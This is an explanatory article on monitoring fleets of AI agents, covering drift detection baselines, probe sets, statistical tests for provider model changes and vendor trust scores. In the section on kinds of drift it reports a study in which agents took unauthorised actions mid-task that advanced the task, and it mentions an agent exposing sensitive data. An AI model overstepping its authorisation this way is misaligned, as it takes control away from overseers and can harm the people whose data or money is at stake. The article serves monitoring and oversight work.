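# Detecting behavioural drift and scoring trust in AI agents that run on different providers' models

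## What drift detection and trust scores are for

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as search, file access or payment systems. Organisations that run many agents use drift detection to notice when one starts to behave differently. Some also summarise each agent's record in a trust score, a single number they use to help decide what the agent may do without a person's approval. Both techniques have long histories in other fields, and in 2026 cloud vendors, open-source toolkits and draft internet standards applied them to agents.

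### A company with 500 agents

Suppose a company runs a fleet of 500 agents. Some answer customers' questions, some match invoices to orders and some issue refunds. One provider (a company that trains or serves models) supplies the model behind 120 of them, and the other 380 run on other providers' models.

A model needs a harness to do this work. The harness is the software that supplies the model's prompts, memory and tool definitions, passes its requests to the tools, and returns the results. Model companies publish benchmark scores from harnesses they have tuned to their own models, according to a Fortune (2026) article on research at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS claims that one harness without such tuning can match or beat those scores across Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, though it has an interest in the claim because the harness is its own. Whether or not the claim is true, the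 harness complicates every comparison within the fleet. If the 120 agents make more mistakes than the 380, the cause may be the model, or it may be prompts written for another provider's model.

Most monitoring starts from the trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. Thoughtworks' *An operating model for enterprise AI agent reliability* describes a case where the final answer alone was not enough. A clinical reviewer on a healthcare analytics platform asked an agent for readmission rates since January 2024 among patients with congestive heart failure on Medicare Advantage, a type of US insurance plan. The agent returned a believable number, but it had also counted patients on Original Medicare, used an outdated grouping of diagnosis codes and started the period a year too early. The consultancy's automated evaluation missed all three errors because the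 query ran and the figure looked reasonable. The reviewer caught them, and engineers who traced the request found stale clinical definitions and missing metadata in the data layer beneath the agent.

### Change, conduct and permission

Anyone who monitors a fleet of AI agents has to determine whether each agent has changed, whether it is behaving acceptably, and how much it should be allowed to do on its own.

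Suppose a provider updates the model behind a refund agent among the 120, and the agent starts looking up the order before every refund instead of about half the time. Tool calls and time per task go up. A reasonable detector will correctly raise an alarm because the agent has drifted, but the agent also pays out less money to customers who had no claim. Now suppose a refund agent among the 380 has last year's returns policy in its prompt and has approved the same kind of invalid refund at the same rate since its first day. Its behaviour hasn't changed, so a drift detector won't raise an alarm, however long the mistake lasts. The readmissions agent could look just as steady if it kept using the same stale codes and returning the same sort of wrong figure.

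What an agent is allowed to do alone should depend on the stakes as well as on its record. The company might let the improved agent issue £40 refunds alone but still want a person to approve a £40,000 refund. It might want this even if it doesn't doubt the agent, because one mistaken £40,000 refund costs more than having a person approve a great many.

People who write about monitoring often confuse these questions, partly because of how they define "drift". TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* defines it as a model's performance getting worse over time. By that definition, the improved refund agent has not drifted, and nobody can identify drift without first judging the quality of the work. It is clearer to define "behavioural drift" as any lasting change in what an agent does on comparable work, for better or worse, and to judge the change afterwards.

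Drift can also mean that an agent steps outside its authorisation in the middle of a single task, as in the preprint *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026). The study sampled 600 such runs, 200 from each of three models, and used three language models to judge whether the first unauthorised action moved the task forward. In 85.4% of runs it did, with no evidence of a competing error, and in another 12.0% it did alongside such evidence. A company that measured only completed tasks might therefore count such an agent among its best. The paper warns against inferring intentions from these figures. When the reasons for failure were also annotated, agreement was barely above chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.085, where 1 means full agreement).

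Some proposals keep these questions separate. Pelto (2026), in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, separates permission from change by contrasting "Is this agent authorized?" with "Is this agent currently acting like itself?" Neither question addresses whether the agent's usual behaviour is good. Sharif (2026), in *ATTP*, distinguishes an agent's identity from the decision to let it take a specific action of a given size at a given moment.

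AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* uses one score to track change, judge conduct and set permissions. The score runs from 0 to 100 and weights accuracy at 25%, safety, consistency and compliance at 20% each, and efficiency at 15%. Consistency partly measures how little the agent's use of tools has drifted. In a made-up example, the refund agent scores 88 for accuracy and 95 for everything else, which gives 93.25. After the update, its accuracy rises to 96 but its consistency falls to 70. Its score drops to 90.25, just under the 91 that AWS requires for full autonomy, so it loses permissions even though it became more accurate.

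There is a decent argument for this outcome. The agent earned its record before the update, so the company now knows less about it than it did last week, and a period of closer supervision takes little effort. But the composite score alone doesn't show why it fell. A changed agent needs a fresh look and perhaps a new baseline (the recorded behaviour used for later comparison), while a misbehaving agent needs repair. AWS treats safety separately, with a minimum that good values elsewhere cannot offset, which limits the damage from averaging. This doesn't help an agent that has changed but hasn't misbehaved.

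### Where the ideas come from

The statistics come from machine learning, where engineers have long had to deal with models that go stale. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, review more than 130 publications on the problem. Write $X$ for the inputs to a model and $y$ for the quantity it tries to predict. Concept drift occurs at time $t+1$ if

$$P_t(X,y) \neq P_{t+1}(X,y).$$

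Since $P_t(X,y) = P_t(X) \times P_t(y|X)$, either factor can change. If only $P(X)$ changes, different cases arrive but the right answer to each stays the same, which is called virtual drift. If $P(y|X)$ changes, the right answers change, and a model that isn't updated gets worse. Business writers usually call a change in inputs "data drift" and a change in the relation between inputs and answers "concept drift". TechTarget's example of data drift is a chatbot that once handled up to 70% of queries alone and now passes almost half to staff because the product range has changed. Its example of concept drift is a fraud detector that blocks honest customers after travel or inflation has altered their spending.

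For agents, $X$ is the work that arrives and $y$ is what the agent does with it. After Christmas, the company's refund agents see more returns, so $P(X)$ changes even though the agents may not have. When the provider updates the model, $P(y|X)$ can change overnight, so the same request leads to different actions. This differs from the older setting, in which the model stays fixed while the world changes.

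The tests still apply. Lu and colleagues point out that once someone has chosen which data to compare, detecting drift amounts to asking whether two samples come from the same distribution. A hypothesis test is then needed to tell whether a measured distance between the samples is more than noise. They also note that drift may occur in features that aren't being monitored. If the company counts only tool calls, it will miss a change in what its agents tell customers.

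Security teams also use baselines. User behaviour analytics builds a profile of each person's normal activity and flags departures from it, on the theory that a thief with a stolen password will not act like the password's owner. In 2015 the research firm Gartner coined the term "user and entity behaviour analytics" to include devices, servers and applications as well. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a security officer at Exabeam, which sells such analytics, proposes doing the same for agents. It argues that the old profiles will not fit, so behaviour should be judged by whether it is unusual for that specific agent. Activity at 3 a.m. may be a warning sign in an employee but is ordinary in an agent, and an agent may contact dozens of services within seconds as part of one legitimate job. The article does not discuss how the causes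 of a sudden change can differ. In a person's account it suggests an intruder, while in an agent it may only reflect a new model version.

Trust scores and drift detectors have different origins. Well before language models, researchers on multi-agent systems studied programs that had to choose partners among other people's programs. *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011) surveys the mechanisms these agents use to evaluate potential partners. The simplest takes the mean of a partner's past ratings. Those programs dealt with strangers, whereas the company with 500 agents owns its agents and can read their traces. It therefore has far better evidence than past ratings, at least until its agents start doing business with someone else's.

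*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) explicitly compares trust scores for agents to credit scores. Credit bureaus gather evidence about a person from many sources, apply a proprietary formula and give lenders a number, from 300 to 850 in the case of FICO. Hood wants trust providers to do the same for agents on a scale from 0 to 1, and invites the existing bureaus to take part. The comparison fits how scores are exchanged better than what they mean. Lenders can check a credit score against who later repaid, but it is less obvious what an agent's score should predict. An agent's history may also belong largely to a model that its provider has since replaced, whereas a credit history belongs to one continuous person.

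### Why the practice spread in 2026

AI agents have become more common and more able to do damage. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. Srikumar and Nguyen also cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. TechRadar quotes a Gartner forecast that 40% of enterprise applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from fewer than 5% in 2025.

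Monitoring everything these agents do takes a lot of storage, money and staff time. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents sign up new clients. If the bank logs every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents, storage and processing become impractical, and other companies hold part of the record and do not share it. Using AI to check the agents' output as it appears adds to the bank's costs. Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations, for example, at first added 23% to the cost of running the model. People must then review what the classifiers flag. In security operations centres, where analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, 71% of staff report burnout.

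As an invented but modest example, suppose each of the 500 agents handles 200 tasks a day, with 20 steps per task. The fleet would produce 100,000 traces and two million steps a day. If the monitoring software flags 1% of traces and each flagged trace takes five minutes to review, the company would need about 83 hours of review a day, or roughly ten full-time reviewers.

Srikumar and Nguyen advise against monitoring everything equally. An agent that summarises meetings needs less attention than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. Network engineers made a similar choice when they began logging perhaps one packet in a thousand. Anthropic has since cut the overhead of its classifiers to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving more intensive analysis for the small share that looks risky. With a trust score for each agent, the ten reviewers can decide where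 to look first, but a wrong score would direct them to the wrong agents.

A more basic objection is that companies should restrain agents with sandboxes and limits on their capabilities instead of monitoring what they do. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that restraints are valuable but reply that they only cover failures someone predicted. That seems right, but it is an argument for monitoring in general and doesn't particularly support reducing the results to one number.

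Even so, products appeared quickly. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, published in April 2026, includes a trust score from 0 to 1000. AWS has its 100-point score, and Pelto, Sharif and Hood each filed a draft standard within the year. Amazon also describes a service that detects drift, though it doesn't use that term. The service samples live agent interactions and can alert a team when, for example, a customer-service agent's satisfaction scores drop by 10% over eight hours.

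TechTarget cites a 2025 survey in which only 48% of organisations said they monitored their production AI for accuracy, drift and misuse. Confidence in automated checks may be falling. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's August survey of organisations with autonomous agents. Of the respondents, 56% already let agents make certain production changes on automated evaluation alone or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. A fall that large in one month could partly reflect who happened to answer.

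### What kinds of evidence exist

Little published work measures real agents that drifted on their own. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a preprint on drift detection, comes closer than most. In its experiment, six production models from six vendors each answered 20 prompts that invite bad conduct, with and without a drift alert placed before the prompt. A seventh model scored the answers on points such as whether the model checked before acting and refused destructive commands. The preprint reports that the alert had a modest effect, which varied from point to point. The drift was still artificial, because the 100 prompts used to test the detector were written by hand to cover typical good and bad patterns. A detector that does well on those prompts may do badly on kinds of drift they don't cover.

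Simulation is further removed from practice. Researchers generate the data and insert the change, so they know exactly when it happened and can count missed and false alarms. The weakness is that they also decide what form the drift takes. The older drift literature depends on simulation too, and Lu and colleagues list ten popular synthetic datasets alongside 14 public real-world ones.

Vendor documentation is good evidence of what a product computes. AWS publishes weights and thresholds precise enough to copy, but no data on whether agents with high scores cause fewer incidents. Microsoft reports more than 9,500 software tests across its toolkit. These can show that the code follows its specification, but a correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to how an agent behaves.

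Draft specifications are less authoritative than they look. Those by Hood, Sharif and Pelto are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and which expire after six months unless renewed. In the draft of 30 October 2026, Hood specifies the range of the score but describes the method for computing it as a placeholder.

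## Choosing the baseline

To tell whether an agent has drifted, a company needs a baseline to compare it with. This can be the agent's behaviour in its first weeks or its most recent weeks, its results on a fixed set of test tasks, or the behaviour of other agents that do the same job. Each baseline reveals different changes, so knowing where changes come from helps a company choose one.

### Where changes come from

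An agent's behaviour depends on the provider's model, the software that serves it, the prompt, the tools, the agent's memory, the context built up in the session, the mix of tasks and the outside data. The company controls only some of these.

When a provider replaces the model, many habits, such as message length and the number and order of tool calls, tend to change on the same day in every agent that uses it. Faults in serving software have less uniform effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, all under unchanged model names. One sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour. After one request went to a wrong server, the user's later requests tended to go there too. Another fault put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and syntax errors into code. In traces,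 faults like these look like bursts of strange errors in some sessions while others stay normal.

Changes to the harness are easy to mistake for a change of model. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes to the product and none to the model. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another added a prompt line that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, and one evaluation later showed that this line caused a 3% drop in performance. A new prompt usually changes traces from a single date. The change is most visible in whatever the prompt mentions (here, shorter messages), though the harm may be elsewhere.

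The remaining change was a bug in how Claude Code handled context. Once a session had sat idle for an hour, the software deleted the agent's earlier reasoning on every later turn instead of once. The agent became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Problems with context appear late in a session or after a pause, so new sessions look normal. The three changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback.

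Changes in outside data can temporarily increase an agent's activity. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a series of tasks in 18 simulated workplaces and made unannounced changes to things such as rules, permissions and the location of resources. The models averaged 10.72 rounds of tool calls per task before a change, 12.70 on the first task it affected and 11.21 by the fourth. GPT-5.4, however, showed no similar rise.

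Memory caught up more slowly. Where agents had correctly recorded the old facts, their notes contained only 21% of the replacements after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. An agent with stale notes may keep trying something that used to work, and it is hard to trace this behaviour to one stored note while the agent is running. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), existing methods mostly trace it afterwards or offline, for instance by replaying the task with something altered.

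An agent may retry a failing tool or switch to others, depending on its model. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents several tools for the same job and secretly changed which ones were reliable. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices. The less capable models often didn't use the reliable tools at all.

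A rise in tool calls could come from a new model, a broken tool, stale memory, a changed rule or harder tasks. The easiest way to narrow down the cause is to store the model, prompt and tool versions with every trace, so that engineers can check whether any of them changed on the day the behaviour did. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends recording model and prompt versions with test results for a similar purpose.

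### Four baselines

Suppose one of the company's agents handles 1,400 invoices a week. In its first month, it opens the contract before approving an invoice 90% of the time. That share then falls by half a percentage point a week, reaching 70% after 40 weeks.

A company can use the agent's own early history as the baseline. It records the agent's first tasks, calculates the average and spread of each measure, and compares every later week with those fixed figures. This works well for slow drift because small changes add up, for example to a gap of 20 points by week 40. It misses any fault that was there from the start, such as a refund agent having last year's returns policy in its prompt.

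A short early history may also be unrepresentative. The Agent Stability Index, a proposed measure of drift, uses a baseline of only 20 interactions. If an agent's long-run rate of opening the contract is 90%, there is about a one-in-eight chance that it opens the contract in all 20 interactions, and about the same chance that it does so in 16 or fewer. Either result would distort every later comparison.

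*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a heavy user's audit of Claude Code logs, reports how many files the agent read per edit. The ratio fell 70%, from 6.6 in the two-week baseline to 2.0 by mid-March. But the first calendar week, for which only a few days of logs survived, had a ratio of 21.8. Using that week alone as the baseline would make the fall 91%, and excluding it would make the fall about two thirds. The direction is clear enough, but the size of the fall depends on the dates chosen for the baseline. Claude wrote the audit from the user's data, which is another reason to treat it as an illustration.

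Early baselines also take time to form. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a monitor for drift within a single conversation. The monitor needed so many turns to establish what was normal that it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, six turns after the first planned change. Detection rules developed on GPT-4o-mini also did badly on other models. One caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations on Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B, which suggests that a company can't learn what is normal on one model and apply it to the rest.

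With a **rolling window**, the company compares this week with, say, the previous four, and moves the window forward each week. Sudden jumps stand out, and the baseline adapts to seasons and new products without anyone having to reset it. Unfortunately, it also adapts to slow drift. The invoice agent's share in any week is only 1.25 points below the average of the previous four weeks, about the size of the random variation in a sample that large. A sensible threshold would produce no alarm in most weeks, even as the share fell to 70%.

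A rolling window would have behaved similarly on the Claude Code logs. The reading ratio fell from 5.2 to 2.8 in one week of February, which the window should catch. If nobody acted on that alarm, the low figures would have filled the window within a month and become the baseline. No later weekly fall was larger than 0.7, so the window might not have raised another alarm.

The length of the window matters too. AWS calculates its trust score over the latest 50 actions. If each of the 20 steps in a typical task counts as an action, the window covers two and a half tasks, so one unusual customer could change the score substantially. AWS also compares each tool call with the agent's past tool use, which covers a longer period, but it doesn't specify how long.

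A **fixed probe set** is a group of test tasks that the company runs several times each to learn how much the results normally vary, then repeats on a schedule and after every known change. Since the inputs stay the same, a different mix of customers can't explain a difference in the results.

The repeated runs are essential because models give varying answers to identical prompts. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) argues that unless this variation is measured first, nobody can tell whether an intervention has reduced it or the apparent reduction is noise. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked each of three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times per question. Comparing the models in pairs, they found 457 cases where the chance of a correct answer had reliably changed. When they compared only one randomly drawn answer from each model, just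 over half of those cases showed no difference.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for probe sets, the share of requests whose outcome changes between two versions of a system:

$$D = \frac{\text{number of requests with } a_i \neq b_i}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test requests, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the types of outcome that the old and new versions produce for request $i$, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. If 12 of 200 test requests change from one outcome to another, $D$ is 0.06. Someone should look at those 12, though the changes aren't necessarily bad. $D$ doesn't count a change from a right answer to a wrong one, because both are answers, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well.

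Probe sets cover only what their designers included, and they become outdated. *Nautilus Compass* warns that real use gradually moves away from any fixed set of reference examples. It addresses this by having users mark false alarms, revising the examples and testing the revised set against the original. *RADE* recommends running a fresh set of tasks alongside the permanent one.

Most probes also start in a clean session. The Claude Code bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so tests in fresh sessions would have missed it. AWS gets somewhat closer to real conditions by mixing artificial test cases into live traffic. It checks which tools the agent calls and in what order, because correct answers can be worded differently.

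The company can compare each agent with the median of similar agents that do the same job in the same week. If January is busy for all of them, the seasonal effect largely cancels out. This baseline can reveal that the refund agent has an outdated policy, provided the others have the current one. It misses any change that affects the whole group at once.

Comparing an agent with its peers also penalises specialists. Suppose most refund agents look up an order 90% of the time, but one that handles gifts does so only 20% of the time because the recipients have no order number. The comparison would flag that agent every week even though it was working correctly. The company could instead watch for changes in the gap between the agent and the group's median, or use narrower groups, though a median of only four agents is unreliable.

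Mixing models in a group causes a similar problem, even before anyone compares vendors' scores. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, all the models did the same tasks in the same harness. Four of them made similar numbers of calls to the simulated workplace (13.07 to 13.81 per task), but their lookups of past records ranged from 0.14 per task for GPT-5.4 to 6.41 for GPT-5.5. A shared baseline would flag one of those agents just for running on a different model.

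It seems best to use several baselines and look at where their results differ. If the 120 agents on one provider's model all change behaviour on the same day and the other 380 don't, the provider's model is the first thing to check. If an agent's live behaviour changes but its probe results don't, the workload, memory or long sessions are more likely causes.

### Pinning a version and resetting after an upgrade

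Many providers let customers request an exact version of a model instead of a general name that always leads to the newest one. This practice, called version pinning, lets customers choose when to upgrade and test the new version first.

Pinning the model is worth doing, but its behaviour can still change. The serving faults of 2025 occurred without any change of model name, which is one reason to also test for unannounced changes. Pinning wouldn't have prevented the Claude Code problems either, since they came from the surrounding product. Pins also expire, as Xu and Wu point out, because vendors retire old models on published schedules and customers must then move or lose access.

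An announced upgrade should start a new baseline because the old one describes a different model. Xu and Wu's comparison of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol shows that average scores can miss many changes on individual questions. They counted a question as reliably changed if the difference was statistically significant and the chance of a correct answer had moved by at least 20 percentage points. Between 12% and 24% of questions reliably changed, depending on the upgrade and the test, and there were both improvements and regressions in every case. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher on average than GPT-5.4 but did reliably worse on 6% of the problems.

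Some regressions matter only to certain customers. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but almost the same when the marking ignored small formatting differences. A program that expects an exact format could fail because of differences that a person might not notice.

Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models had room to change, so their percentages may not apply to ordinary work. They also used single questions rather than agent tasks. *AutoLab* (2026) compared four older models with their successors on 36 agent tasks, keeping the harness fixed. Three of the newer models did modestly better, but Qwen 3.6 Plus's average score over three attempts was 0.09 lower than Qwen 3.5 Plus's.

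Going back to the old model version does not undo every effect of an upgrade. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether search results are relevant. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 produced a regression rate of 6.7%, even though the overall score nearly doubled. Returning from 3.1 to 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgments.

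The study closest to trust scores is by Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*. It tested whether scores for truthfulness, fairness and safety carry over from one generation of an open model to the next. The researchers took three successive generations from each of four model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) and tested them on five benchmarks. They used the same 200 items from each benchmark every time, with three versions of the prompt. Four lines, five benchmarks and two upgrades per line give 40 transitions. For each one they calculated

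$$\text{SDR} = 100\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}),$$

where $s$ is the score averaged over the three prompts, as a fraction between 0 and 1.

The mean absolute change was 8.00 percentage points, but some changes were much larger. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, the truthfulness score fell from 51.3% to 24.7%, and the other four scores also fell.

To judge whether 8 points is a lot, Fan and colleagues simulated scores as if the success rate had stayed the same between generations. For each combination of model line, benchmark and prompt, they pooled the correct answers of all three generations into one success rate. They then drew random scores for each generation from that rate and calculated the mean absolute change, repeating this 5,000 times. The simulated changes averaged 2.22 points, so the observed change was 3.6 times as large.

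Fan and colleagues call the 2.22 a reference scale and do not present it as a significance test. They kept only the number of correct answers in each test, not the result for each item, so their simulation treats all scores as independent. However, every generation answered the same items, and each model answered them under three related prompts. Reusing items makes real differences less noisy than the simulation assumes, while the related prompts make them more noisy, so the 2.22 could be too high or too low. The 40 transitions aren't independent either, because both upgrades in a line involve the middle generation.

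Of the 40 transitions, 19 (47.5%) were regressions. This share is weak evidence by itself, since chance alone would make about half of the transitions negative. Together with the size of the changes, it suggests that a new generation in this sample was about as likely to score lower as higher. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions. The result doesn't directly cover the large commercial models behind most company agents, though Xu and Wu's findings are consistent with it.

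Fan and colleagues recommend testing again after any change to a model's weights, tokenizer (which splits text into units), chat template, size or instruction training. For agents, AWS runs its tests after every change to the prompt, configuration or tools. Starting a new history each time would be excessive, because an agent whose prompt changes weekly would never build up much of one. A reasonable compromise is to rerun the probe set after every change, but start a new history only after a new model or a clear shift in the results.

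If the new model skips a check that the old one performed, resetting the baseline makes the omission look normal. The company should therefore run both versions on the probe set before switching and decide whether the differences are acceptable. It should also keep the old baseline so that it can detect a slow decline across several upgrades.

### Correcting for a changed workload

An agent can seem to drift when only its mix of work has changed. For example, a refund agent that handles two kinds of task may treat each exactly as before, but its overall behaviour can still change if disputed claims become more common after Christmas.

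| Task type | Share in November | Share in January | Tool calls per task, both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple return | 80% | 50% | 4 |
| Disputed claim | 20% | 50% | 10 |

The average rises from 5.2 tool calls per task to 7.0, or by 35%. To correct for this, the company can reweight January's results by November's shares. If $w_k$ is the share of task type $k$ in the baseline and $m_k$ is the current average for that type, the corrected average is

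$$\sum_k w_k m_k = 0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 10 = 5.2.$$

Matching also removes the apparent drift, by comparing the same number of each type of task from both months. If each month had 1,000 tasks, the company could pick 500 simple returns and 200 disputed claims from each, and the average would be 5.7 in both November and January.

A changed workload can also hide drift. If the agent had begun to cut corners on disputed claims and made only 7 calls for each, January's raw average would be 5.5, close to November's 5.2. The reweighted average would be 4.6, and the average for disputed claims alone would have fallen by 30%.

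Researchers also make the mistake of comparing models on different test scenarios. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) corrects an earlier draft in which Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.629 lower than Opus 4.6 on restraint in giving advice. The two models had only four test scenarios in common. When the researchers ran both on the same 30, Opus 4.7 scored 0.30 higher.

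The Claude Code audit is harder to settle. Its user went from running one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project in February to running five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. This expansion might have lowered the ratio of reads to edits, since new projects might need less reading per edit, but it can't explain the whole drop because the ratio had already fallen by mid-February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, pointed to a change on 9 February that let the model decide how long to reason. He also thought the analysis was probably less reliable because the logs no longer displayed the model's reasoning. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says the symptoms closely match the causes that Anthropic later confirmed, but notes that Anthropic's account does not verify every claim.

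For reweighting to work, the company should define task types by what the customer asked for, not by what the agent did. Otherwise, a change in the agent's behaviour will also change how its tasks are classified. Reweighting doesn't correct for tasks getting harder within a type, and a type with only ten cases gives an unreliable average whatever its weight. If customers start asking for something entirely new, the company has no earlier behaviour to reweight and has to build a baseline for that work.

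## Testing whether a provider's model has changed

A company can check its own records to see whether it changed a prompt or a tool, but those records don't cover changes to the provider's model. The company reaches the model only through an API, which takes in text and returns text, so it has to treat the model as a black box and look for changes in the answers.

### Comparing two sets of answers

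A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws the next one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model approves a borderline refund 90% of the time and passes it to a person 10% of the time. Two runs of the same request will have different outcomes 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the model is the same. Matching answers are also weak evidence that the model hasn't changed. If the approval rate has fallen to 70%, an old answer and a new one will still both be approvals 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7).

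Customers can often reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software should always pick the most likely token, but some variation remains. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that other customers' requests in the same batch and differences in hardware can slightly alter the calculation. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the software picks.

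Evaluators can detect a change by sending the same probes many times on two dates and applying a two-sample test, which checks whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from one distribution. For a simple outcome, comparing counts is enough. If the model approved 90 of 100 identical requests in May and 70 of 100 in June, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 tries.

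Free text is harder because two long answers almost never match exactly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar answers are within each set and between the two sets. If $x$ and $x'$ are old answers to a prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are new ones,

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

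The function $k$, known as a kernel, measures the similarity of two answers. Gao and colleagues' preferred kernel counts the positions at which the tokens match, up to a maximum length $L$:

$$k(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{x_i = y_i\}.$$

For example, suppose the old answers are "refund approved today" and "refund approved tomorrow", and the new ones are "refund declined today" and "refund declined tomorrow". If each word counts as a token, the two old answers match in two positions, and so do the two new ones. An old and a new answer match in 1.5 positions on average, so the estimated MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

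To find out whether an MMD of 1 is large, the company can use a permutation test. The test pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of splits with an MMD at least as large as the original. Four answers can be split into pairs in only three ways, and two of these give an MMD of 1. The p-value is therefore two thirds, which is no evidence of a change, so the company needs more answers.

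This kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it misses some changes no matter how many answers are collected. Suppose the old model answered "approved today" half the time and "declined tomorrow" the other half, while the new model answers "approved tomorrow" and "declined today" equally often. Each word is as common at each position as before, so the true MMD is zero. Other kernels can detect any difference in principle, but they often need far more data.

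The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real change. Gao and colleagues measured it with sets of 25 prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. They altered the models by adding a hidden statistical watermark to the text or by quantising the weights (storing them less precisely to save money). With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the median power was 77.4%. Power rose with more answers. Longer answers sharply reduced the power of the older tests they tried, but had less effect on the string kernel.

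Power also depended heavily on the model. The test always detected a switch to 8-bit weights in Llama-3 70B, but detected the same switch in Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate. A pass may therefore mean only that the test was too weak for that model. Replacing one model with another was much easier to detect, with 100% power except between some Llama models.

### Tracking token probabilities

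An answer shows which token the software drew, but not how likely that token was. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team built a test that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records these values. After repeating this on two occasions, they calculate

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

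where $n$ is the number of different tokens that appeared in the lists, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ on the two occasions. If "Hello" moves from −0.10 to −0.30 and "Hi" from −2.40 to −1.50, $S$ is 0.55. A permutation test then shows whether ordinary fluctuation could explain the difference.

Prompting a model with the letter "x" can reveal a change in how it handles refunds, because retraining and quantisation usually alter weights throughout the model, which shifts its probabilities on unrelated text too. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B further on computer code, they could similarly detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia articles.

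Chauvin and colleagues compared their test with the string-kernel test and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. They made 290 altered versions of five open models, some only very slightly different from the original. AUC in the table is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices.

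| Method | What the API must return | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| String-kernel test | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The test costs far less, but its accuracy advantage over the algebra questions is within the margin of error. The researchers also designed the benchmark, which only included models with at most 8 billion parameters. A test of the first token can miss changes that appear later in an answer, such as a provider shortening answers at busy times.

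The main drawback is that most APIs don't return log-probabilities. OpenRouter is a gateway to many providers, and each of its endpoints serves one model from one provider. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned log-probabilities.

### The ChatGPT comparison of 2023

Interest in this problem grew in 2023, when many users thought GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On its best-known task, deciding whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

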